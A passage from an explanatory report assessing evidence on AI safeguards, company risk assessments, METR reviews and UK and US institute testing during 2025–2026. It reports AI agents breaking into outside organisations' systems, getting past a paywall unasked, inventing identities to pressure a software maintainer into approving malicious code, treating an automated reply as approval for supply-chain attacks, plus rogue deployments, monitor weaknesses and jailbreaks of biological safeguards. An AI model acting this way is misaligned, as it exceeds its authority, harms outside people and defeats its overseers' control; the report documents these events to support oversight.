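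That same November, psychologists in Britain tested ChatGPT-5 by playing people in crisis. eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* reports that when one character talked about "purifying" himself and his wife with fire, the model did not challenge him at first. Examples like this show that serious failures still happened after OpenAI's announced improvements, or shortly before them, but not how often. In *ChatGPT-5 Provides Unsafe Mental Health Advice, UK Study Finds* (2025), the OECD's monitor of AI incidents classified the study as an incident that had directly led to harm, even though the characters were invented. Anyone using such a database to track real injuries should first remove the tests.

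### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, settings and filters for users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media had just tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts, so it reran the same prompts after the launch. It published the results in October as *ChatGPT for Teens* and rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk".

Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline. For these 201 prompts, the replies changed as follows:

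| What the reply did | Before the launch | After |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| Encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The third row is the fairest summary of crisis referrals, and it fell by only about six replies, which could easily be chance. The fall in hotline mentions is harder to attribute to chance. On prompts about depression, ChatGPT named a hotline 63% of the time before the launch and 3% afterwards. But its advice was often good, and sometimes better than before. It generally did not help with self-harm or extreme dieting, and it refused all romantic or sexual roleplay.

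Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the new teen settings may not have caused the differences. It also found that ChatGPT gave a crisis resource for 27 of the 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which needed one. If OpenAI added hotlines to every response, the scores in the table would improve, but teenagers might learn to ignore the hotlines.

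The biggest dispute is over alerts to parents. Testers linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts and wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. OpenAI aims to alert parents within an hour, after an employee reviews the conversation, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

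OpenAI replied that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent links the accounts. In a statement to Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), the company said most of the testing may have ended before then. Common Sense Media checked and found some of its accounts had been linked for longer than three hours, but did not publish how many.

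The testers concluded that alerts depend on weeks of worrying conversations, because only accounts with that history had produced any. Those accounts had also been linked for weeks, so the delay OpenAI describes could explain some of the same results. A tester could separate the two explanations by linking a new account, leaving it unused for a day and then sending a single explicit message. Even if OpenAI is right, parents had a gap of several hours in their protection, and the company updated its help page to mention the gap only after seeing the draft assessment. OpenAI had also announced alerts about eating disorders on 18 August, but they did not start until 10 September.

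Some teenagers never get these protections. Testers registered several accounts with an age of 19 and sent about 1,000 messages from them over a week, including some that gave their age as 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never switched on the teen settings. A company could therefore improve those settings without helping teenagers on such accounts.

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, which did the testing, gets some of its money from the OpenAI Foundation, Engadget reports. That makes a bias against OpenAI less likely, but the testers' definition of failure may still be wrong. In one test, an invented 14-year-old told ChatGPT that her abusive father would kill her if it contacted him. The testers counted the lack of an alert as a failure, but if her father had been the linked parent, an alert could have put her in more danger.

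### Evidence of less harm

None of these studies followed real users to see whether a safeguard reduced harm. OpenAI's estimates come closest, because they concern replies that real people in distress received. Scripted tests supply the evidence both for ChatGPT's teen settings and for the claim that biological safeguards have become harder to break. The biology trial measured what people achieved, but with the filters off.

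There are too few biological weapons attacks to compare, so expert effort and trials of uplift may remain the best evidence. Direct evidence is possible for users in distress. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT now reportedly has over a billion weekly users, so the same share would be about 1.5 million people a week.

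OpenAI also introduced the teen settings gradually. It could have randomly chosen which accounts got them first and later asked the teenagers in both groups, with their consent, whether they had talked to an adult, sought treatment or hurt themselves. Some would not answer or would not tell the truth, and the researchers would need a plan to help anyone who reported being in danger. But a difference between the groups would be evidence about harm, which neither OpenAI's guides nor Common Sense Media's prompts can provide.

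## How have companies' own risk assessments fared against outside review and events?

None of the studies of safeguards measured the risk that remains once every safeguard is in place, so readers depend on the companies' own risk assessments for that. Outsiders can check an assessment by reviewing its evidence and reasoning, and events sometimes show that a company was wrong about something the assessment relied on.

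### A survey of 16 employees

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from automated research and development "very low". The risk is that AI could take over research, especially on AI itself, and make progress too fast for people to control. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and therefore could not automate research in general. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of its tests of how well a model works independently had become too easy to be informative.

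The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 45% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was 0.1%, so even 16 identical answers could not have shown that the chance was very low.

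Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never answered the question directly, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no". In fact, 15 of the 16 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

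METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But following up on only the high answers can bias a survey even if nobody feels pressured. Suppose three employees misread the question and answer too high, while three others misread it and answer too low. If the company contacts only the first three, it corrects only their mistakes. Each correction is legitimate, but the final count understates how capable the employees believe the model is.

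The wording may have pushed answers the same way. Employees were told in the survey's introduction that the company would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached the next level of concern, and the main question appeared in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI changes their own work, because its earlier trials with software developers had shown this to be hard.

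Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because research could speed up enormously without full automation. This could happen if AI did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction. Anthropic also assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right, but wanted an argument for it.

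METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests had shown that Opus 4.6 could not do research in important fields, and nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated one during its months of public use. Without this other evidence, METR would probably have rejected the rating. So Anthropic's conclusion was probably true, but its report did not establish it. Anthropic also did not have the evidence from public use when it decided to release the model.

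The review had some effect on what Anthropic told the public. METR shared its criticisms in March and April and expected Anthropic to correct the survey result. On 8 May, nine weeks after the review officially began, METR published one review of the original report and another that took the correction into account. Neither covered Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had by then.

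### Sabotage and rogue agents

METR had already looked at a different danger, that a model might secretly work against the company that runs it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence on Opus 4.6 clearly, but that more analysis would have improved the report in places. METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

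In February and March METR also assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. It asked whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it hard to shut down. It expected rogue deployments to become a more serious problem within months.

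This conclusion is more worrying than Anthropic's February rating of sabotage risk as "very low but not negligible". The two are compatible, though, because Anthropic was estimating the risk of a catastrophe, while METR was asking about something smaller that might come before one.

### How much faster is Anthropic's research?

The biggest dispute between Anthropic and METR in 2026 was about how much AI is speeding up AI research. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic also became less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests had become too easy to show further improvement.

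METR later read a private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version put the best estimate of the acceleration just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

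"Not yet by a factor of 2" is true of 1.97, but it would also be true of 1.2, so readers can't tell from it how close the company is to a warning level. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative, and judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as Scripps News reported. METR again agreed with Anthropic that the chance of a catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It published this view on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July.

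#### METR's estimate

METR published its own measurement the same day, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and held about 15 interviews. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. They found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

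An outsider could not have made this estimate, because it depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express reports that the company finished training three of them between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. Adding the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

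METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast depends heavily on the baseline. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. In a hypothetical example, a company's index rises by 10 points a year at first and later by 19, which is 1.9 times as fast. If the early scores missed some progress and the true early rise was 13 points a year, the later rise is less than 1.5 times as fast.

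METR's team disagreed about how to interpret the evidence. Most of those who worked on the project estimated that the rate was about twice the old one, and said they would not be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times the old one. They had expected diminishing returns to make a large acceleration unlikely, so their estimate at least did not confirm what they already believed.

#### Is this a doubling caused by AI?

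In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. According to thezvi, the card estimated that research was at least 1.5 times as fast. METR's figure of 1.9 covers all of the acceleration, while the card was about only the part that AI caused, so the two need not conflict.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The pace rose to 1.9 times the old one, and 80% of that 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. For AI alone to have doubled the pace, the total would have had to reach 2.25 times. METR's interval includes 2.25, so its main estimate doesn't settle whether AI caused a doubling. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models as the cause, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

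Some of METR's other evidence is harder to reconcile with the card. METR found the interviews and staff surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of the report and of Anthropic's policy, thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". So the two sides' numbers are fairly close, and they disagree more about whether numbers this uncertain and this near the threshold should count as a warning.

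Many of the other figures in this debate measure something else entirely:

| What someone measured or estimated | Times the earlier level, or the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Growth in benchmark scores, Anthropic's models | 1.9 |
| Growth in benchmark scores, all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Output per Anthropic researcher, from coding agents alone | more than 2 |
| Code that each Anthropic engineer adds per day | 8 |
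| Productivity that Anthropic staff report with its best internal model | about 12 |
| Change in the value of their work that 349 technical workers report | 1.4 to 2 |

The third figure comes from Kwa (2026), a METR researcher; others at METR disagree with him. He started from the eightfold increase in code and assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Even Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The last figure is the median from a METR survey of technical workers in general, and METR gives reasons to doubt that the true change is so large.

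A large productivity gain on some tasks can produce a much smaller gain overall. Suppose AI makes someone 12 times as fast at 80% of a job and no faster at the rest. A job that took 100 hours now takes 20 plus 80/12, or about 27 hours, so the person is less than four times as fast overall. Experiments also need computing power, which doesn't increase just because a company's researchers work faster.

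It is also unclear what people mean when they report such gains. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses an earlier claim of a fourfold gain, which Anthropic had said it took seriously. Taken literally, the claim means that the company would be just as happy to give up its AI tools if every technical employee did everything four times as fast, including meetings. The post considers a gain of that size very unlikely.

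Faster progress on benchmarks leaves less time for safety work. If a company needs six months to repair a weakness in its safeguards, at 1.9 times the old pace its models will improve in that time almost as much as they used to in a year. Faster progress doesn't by itself mean higher risk, though. METR's figure covers well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower.

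#### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of how quickly training methods are improving and details of what might slow progress, but let METR publish its main conclusions. METR wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who saw it might have reached a different conclusion. The public has to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks is ideal.

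Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied the same day that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his explanation that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would make the risks worse. He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands under its Responsible Scaling Policy.

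McCandlish's argument is serious, because a description of what makes AI research faster would help anyone who wanted to speed it up, and METR was worried about that. But the argument applies better to details of methods than to a number such as the private report's best estimate. Anthropic could have told readers in August that the figure was close to two without teaching a competitor anything.

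Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. Bot Mutiny reports that it did so about halfway through the project, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check could have shown how much computing power the company devotes to safety when it could use the same power to improve its products.

### Agents that entered other organisations' systems

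Events can reveal errors that a reviewer would miss. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents entered systems that belonged to organisations outside the company running them. In three of these cases, the company believed that it was running a contained test:

| Incident | When it happened | How the company found out | When it became public | Who disclosed it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face reported an attack, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
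| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' systems | From April | It searched its old transcripts | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | It found the case in transcripts that its first search had missed | September | Anthropic |

Hugging Face told the public about the attack three days after it ended. OpenAI took another four days to establish that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic's first three break-ins were disclosed between three and four months after the earliest of them, and the fourth more than seven months after it happened. The government was notified 84 days after an agent entered a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme.

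These delays combine the time a company takes to notice an incident with the time it takes to tell anyone. Most of Anthropic's delay seems to have come before it knew about the break-ins. A rule requiring companies to report incidents within a few days of discovery would have made little difference there, but a routine search of transcripts might have saved months. The 84-day total in the Medicare case doesn't show which kind of delay accounted for most of it.

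A long delay also affects every risk assessment that a company publishes in the meantime. Anthropic's fourth case happened before the company rated the risk of sabotage in February and before METR reviewed its sabotage report in March. METR had the unredacted text and could ask questions, but it could not ask about a break-in that Anthropic hadn't found. Similarly, METR's May review did not cover the chapters on chemical and biological weapons, so METR had no occasion to find that Anthropic's weapons filters were off on contractors' platforms. METR was good at finding weak arguments in these reports, but it was not inspecting the company's systems.

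#### What the companies had said about isolation

OpenAI had promised constant oversight of its experimental models, according to California's lawsuit. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, published on 26 August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from each other, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Effective constant oversight should have caught activity on this scale before the victim did.

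Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and found some. They examined the system as it stood on and before 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected the system in actual use, but METR has not verified the fixes.

Anthropic had also wrongly believed that its security tests were isolated in at least four cases. Two other incidents in Bot Mutiny's summaries show that better isolation of a company's own tests would not be enough. In one, during an internal statistics project, Claude got past a paywall to collect Georgia vote counts, although nobody had asked it to. Anthropic says Claude reached no individual voter records. In the other, during a test run by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real person who maintains software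 on GitHub, a code-sharing site, into approving malicious code. The institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real harm.

None of these incidents was the kind of catastrophe that risk ratings cover, so they don't disprove a rating of "very low". But the rating should change if it relied on the belief that tests were secure. Suppose an assessor thinks there is an 80% chance that a company's isolation is good and a 20% chance that it is poor. Good isolation has a 5% chance of letting an agent escape in a given year, and poor isolation has a 50% chance. The chance that the isolation is good and an agent escapes that year is therefore 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, and the chance that it is poor and an agent escapes is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. If an agent does escape, the assessor should be about 71% sure (0.10 / 0.14) that the isolation is poor, even if the escape did no damage.

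Anthropic has raised its risk ratings in some areas, as it did for Mythos Preview, though not always because of an incident. The clearest case of a company correcting a published rating because of its own error came after Anthropic discovered the missing weapons filters. The change from "very low" to "low" doesn't show whether Anthropic thinks the risk was slightly higher than it had said or ten times higher.

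### Which reviews reach the public

Most of the corrections described here made the danger look greater. Anthropic's survey result, its public wording on acceleration, its rating of weapons risk and its first count of break-ins all made the danger look smaller than later information did. But four cases are too few to prove a bias, since if errors in either direction were equally likely, all four would understate the danger one time in 16. Reviewers also look harder for understated risks than for overstated ones, and a company that had been too cautious would have less reason to announce it.

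The cases provide better evidence of how a bias could arise. Anthropic followed up only the survey answers that implied higher risk, and in August it chose the less alarming of two accurate descriptions. Neither choice required anyone to lie, and both would be encouraged by the pressure Karnofsky described to conclude that models lacked dangerous abilities.

Companies also influence which reviews exist. METR's *Featured Research* page lists 22 risk assessments and model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026. METR marks 19 as partnerships with companies and the other three as having no company involvement. Those three cover models that anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Outsiders can test the public version of a closed model without permission, but they need the company's agreement to see internal data or unreleased models.

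Four of the seven risk assessments on the list concern Anthropic alone. Its mistakes are therefore better known than those of companies that METR has examined less, and a count of published criticisms would rank Anthropic, the most open company, as the most careless. Mowshowitz, in the thezvi newsletter, gave Anthropic credit for its openness. He had expected mistakes at least as bad as those in its August report, but had not expected the company to reveal them all. He added that his favourable view assumes it isn't leaving out the worst.

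When METR assessed four companies, it let any participant withdraw at any point before approving the use of its private information, and agreed not to disclose the withdrawal. All four named companies stayed, but readers can't know whether a fifth began and left. This option could distort the record considerably. If half of 100 assessments go badly for the company, and companies withdraw from half of those, only 25 of the remaining 75, or a third, are bad.

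METR acknowledged that it depends on good relations with companies and that in some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A commenter on METR's post remarked that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. One team member on the November project had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without this conflict of interest reviewed that person's work.

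METR has nonetheless published conclusions that companies would probably have preferred to avoid. Anthropic could have vetoed both the May review and the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but vetoed neither. The companies in the four-company assessment had no right to approve the final report. In November METR told readers that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence, although METR knew it might lose future access by criticising redactions. Because METR had reasons to leave out its criticisms, the ones it published are fairly strong evidence. Readers learn much less when METR publishes no criticism of a company, because the company may have performed well, withdrawn early or never given METR access.

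## What have public institutes and oversight boards changed?

METR can review only what a company agrees to show it. Public institutes and company boards could in principle do more, because a government can pass a law that opens models to inspection, and a board can order its own company to wait. But power to lower risk is not evidence of having lowered it. A governance body that claims to have made AI safer would have to show four things:

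1. It did something, such as testing a model or holding a summit.
2. It found something that mattered.
3. A company made a change because of the finding.
4. The change made harm less likely, or less severe, than it would otherwise have been.

Activity is the easiest of these to document. The UK AI Security Institute, or AISI, lists £66 million of funding a year and access to leading models before release. The UK government goes further, and says that AISI's work "strengthens safeguards in real systems" and helps companies make decisions about deployment. To check that, a reader has to know what the companies would have done without AISI. The public evidence takes each body a different distance:

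| Body | What it found | What companies changed | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Flaws in every system it tested | OpenAI strengthened its safeguards | Attacks became harder; effect on harm unknown |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI fixed both | Lower for that product's users; size unknown |
| International summits | Little themselves, but they led to a scientific report | More companies published safety frameworks | Unknown |
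| EU AI Office | Too early to judge | Too early to judge | Too early to judge |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's oversight bodies | Mostly confidential | No clear public case | Outsiders can't tell |

### Flaws that OpenAI fixed

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the American government. In July 2025 it looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new flaws that could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on other websites.

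CAISI first thought the product's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

This case comes closest to showing all four things, although nobody knows how much risk the repair removed. That depends on who would have found the flaws next. If OpenAI would have taken another six months to find them, and attackers had a 2% chance of finding them each month, the early repair removed an 11% chance of an attack. If OpenAI's staff would have found them the following week, it removed almost no risk.

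AISI's work with OpenAI lasted longer. Starting in May 2025, it attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. AISI looked for weaknesses, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI tried again. It filed more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to engineering fixes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its rules, and some to further training of its filters. Several of the flaws AISI found had let harmful material pass in or out without triggering moderation.

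By the end, AISI could still find jailbreaks that worked across many requests, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings. OpenAI had switched off account bans for AISI, whereas an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finding one. According to OpenAI, AISI believes the safeguards became substantially stronger.

Nearly all of this comes from OpenAI, which presented it as a success. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, AISI welcomed the account but added no figures of its own. Both sides benefit from a story of successful cooperation, but the details are specific enough that either institute could have contradicted them. It is harder to tell how much credit AISI deserves, because OpenAI's safeguards also went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing. It is also hard to tell how much AISI contributed to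 the 40-fold difference in jailbreaking effort that it measured between two systems.

Other official claims are much less specific. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister's answer from March that AISI had identified a large number of vulnerabilities in AI models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the number at "dozens". Such a count is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the flaws were, how many the companies fixed, and how long the fixes took.

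### Testing by invitation

Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected partners without giving it to AISI. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before its release.

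Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations. Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed it.

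Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days. That matches the time between 24 September, when the press reported the request, and 11 October, when it reported the reversal. Mythos 5.1 had already been in use for three weeks when the first report appeared, so AISI went without access to that model for longer.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute could still test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps", and it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Given the White House's request, Anthropic's refusal doesn't suggest that the company had something to hide, but AISI still can't find flaws in a model without testing it.

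The American government has much more leverage. In June it temporarily barred foreign users from two Anthropic models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the government was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. These orders change what companies do, but their effect on risk is less clear, because a restriction that keeps a model from criminals may also keep it from foreign banks and agencies that want to find and fix their own weaknesses.

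AISI and CAISI don't need permission to test a model that anyone can download. In July they jointly assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American models.

### Findings that did not reassure

Three of AISI's reports in 2026 gave the public more reason to worry, which is evidence against the view that public testing exists to calm people.

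AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers AISI's own mistakes in the test in which Claude Mythos 5 pressured a software maintainer on GitHub. In 122 runs, seven models tried to break into simulated computer networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%).

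These percentages are a poor guide to how often it would happen elsewhere. One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents, and later agents found and used its accounts, so the runs influenced each other. AISI also doesn't know when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

AISI admitted that the design of its test had partly enabled the behaviour. It had switched off the developers' filters and given the agents open internet access, a risk it had judged acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task legitimately. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. The misbehaviour began on 25 July. AISI noticed it three days later through general security monitoring and shut the tests down within about an hour.

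A test meant to reveal danger had itself created danger, and in several cases only an alert person prevented real harm. The best-documented change after this finding was to AISI's own practices. AISI promised tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring, a search of its old tests for similar behaviour, and an outside review by METR. On 1 October it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

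#### The test of GPT-6 Astra

In September AISI reported on the same kind of test, this time run in a simulation with no live systems. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on outside software that was not part of its task in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. The attacks involved planting malicious code in software that other people use.

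Astra often requested permission first. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. After AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits clearer, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

OpenAI's safety claims for Astra seem to suggest the opposite. OpenAI said Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and workplace tests. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes another comparison, in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

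Both sets of results may be accurate, because a model can behave better in most situations but worse in one, and AISI built its test from earlier incidents, with OpenAI's cyber filters off. Either result could also be misleading if Astra recognised the tests, and AISI names this as the main limitation of its own test. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's comparisons would have thought the new model was safer in every respect. OpenAI described the outside findings in Astra's system card, as Socket notes, but left them out of the launch announcement.

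OpenAI went ahead with Astra's release after AISI tested it. This doesn't mean that OpenAI ignored the result, since its standard safeguards are meant to block such attacks. There is good evidence for AISI's finding, but no dated public record of any changes OpenAI made to those safeguards because of it.

#### The network that lasted one test

The third report, in December, covered Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had spent five months building. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) described a run of just over five hours, which was much faster than usual.

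The models had no safeguards, and the network had no human defenders and lacked some standard Windows protections. A misconfigured router also gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. The result is good evidence that the models' abilities have grown, but weak evidence about what a criminal could do with the product OpenAI sells. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports a similar point from OpenAI, which said that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter protections. AISI published its result two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale.

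This finding could lower risk even if OpenAI changed nothing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used it to urge organisations to reassess their defences. The centre warned that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date and told organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online. Its deputy technology chief said none of this advice was new, only more urgent. The advice's effect would be fairly easy to measure, for instance by counting the old systems reachable from the internet before the warning and six months after it.

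### Who examines the institutes?

British politicians have begun to ask how well this system works. In a letter of 4 September, the chair of the science committee asked the minister for AI whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face attack, and what rules required anyone to report such incidents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In October another committee questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then four AI companies, and finally AISI (UK Parliament, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The committee will compare the evidence with protections proposed in a new cybersecurity bill.

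Hearings like these can reveal disagreements, but they don't audit what AISI or CAISI has achieved. An auditor with the right clearance could sample an institute's vulnerability reports and find out when the company received each one, what it changed, and whether the attack still worked afterwards. The auditor could also ask the company's engineers which flaws they already knew about. Some answers would be self-serving, but dated internal records would help check them.

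METR's planned review of the July incident has a narrower purpose. It could show whether AISI now runs its tests safely, but not whether those tests reduce risk for anyone else.

### Summits and voluntary reports

The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, and several governments and companies agreed there that governments should help test new models before release. The summit may therefore deserve part of the credit for the flaws AISI and CAISI later found. But the British government had already started building its institute, so some of this would probably have happened anyway.

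At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to a more specific request, promising to publish safety frameworks before the following summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each published one in the weeks before the deadline, and xAI published a draft. The timing is good evidence that the promise changed what some companies did. There is less evidence that it changed what Anthropic and OpenAI did, since they had already published frameworks in 2023. Mistral also signed, but the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from it in 2026.

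The Paris and New Delhi summits put less emphasis on extreme risks. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration. At New Delhi, in February 2026, companies made voluntary commitments to share data about how people use AI and to test models in more languages. Testing in more languages might reveal safeguards that fail outside English. A company could then show progress by publishing refusal rates for each language before and after a fix.

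Officials have also kept working together between summits. Ten other countries have set up bodies like AISI, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and several use AISI's testing software. An international network of these institutes met in Seoul in July 2026 to agree on good practice. Shared methods make results easier to compare, but they lower risk only if a company or government acts on the results.

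Voluntary reporting has similar limits. The 20 organisations in the OECD analysis answered a questionnaire based on the G7's 2023 code of conduct, and few of them checked their controls against real-world outcomes. Organisations that volunteer to describe their risk management probably take it more seriously than most, so such checks may be even rarer elsewhere. The OECD could learn more by asking each organisation to choose one control and report how often the problem it addresses occurred before and after the control was introduced.

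### The EU's new powers

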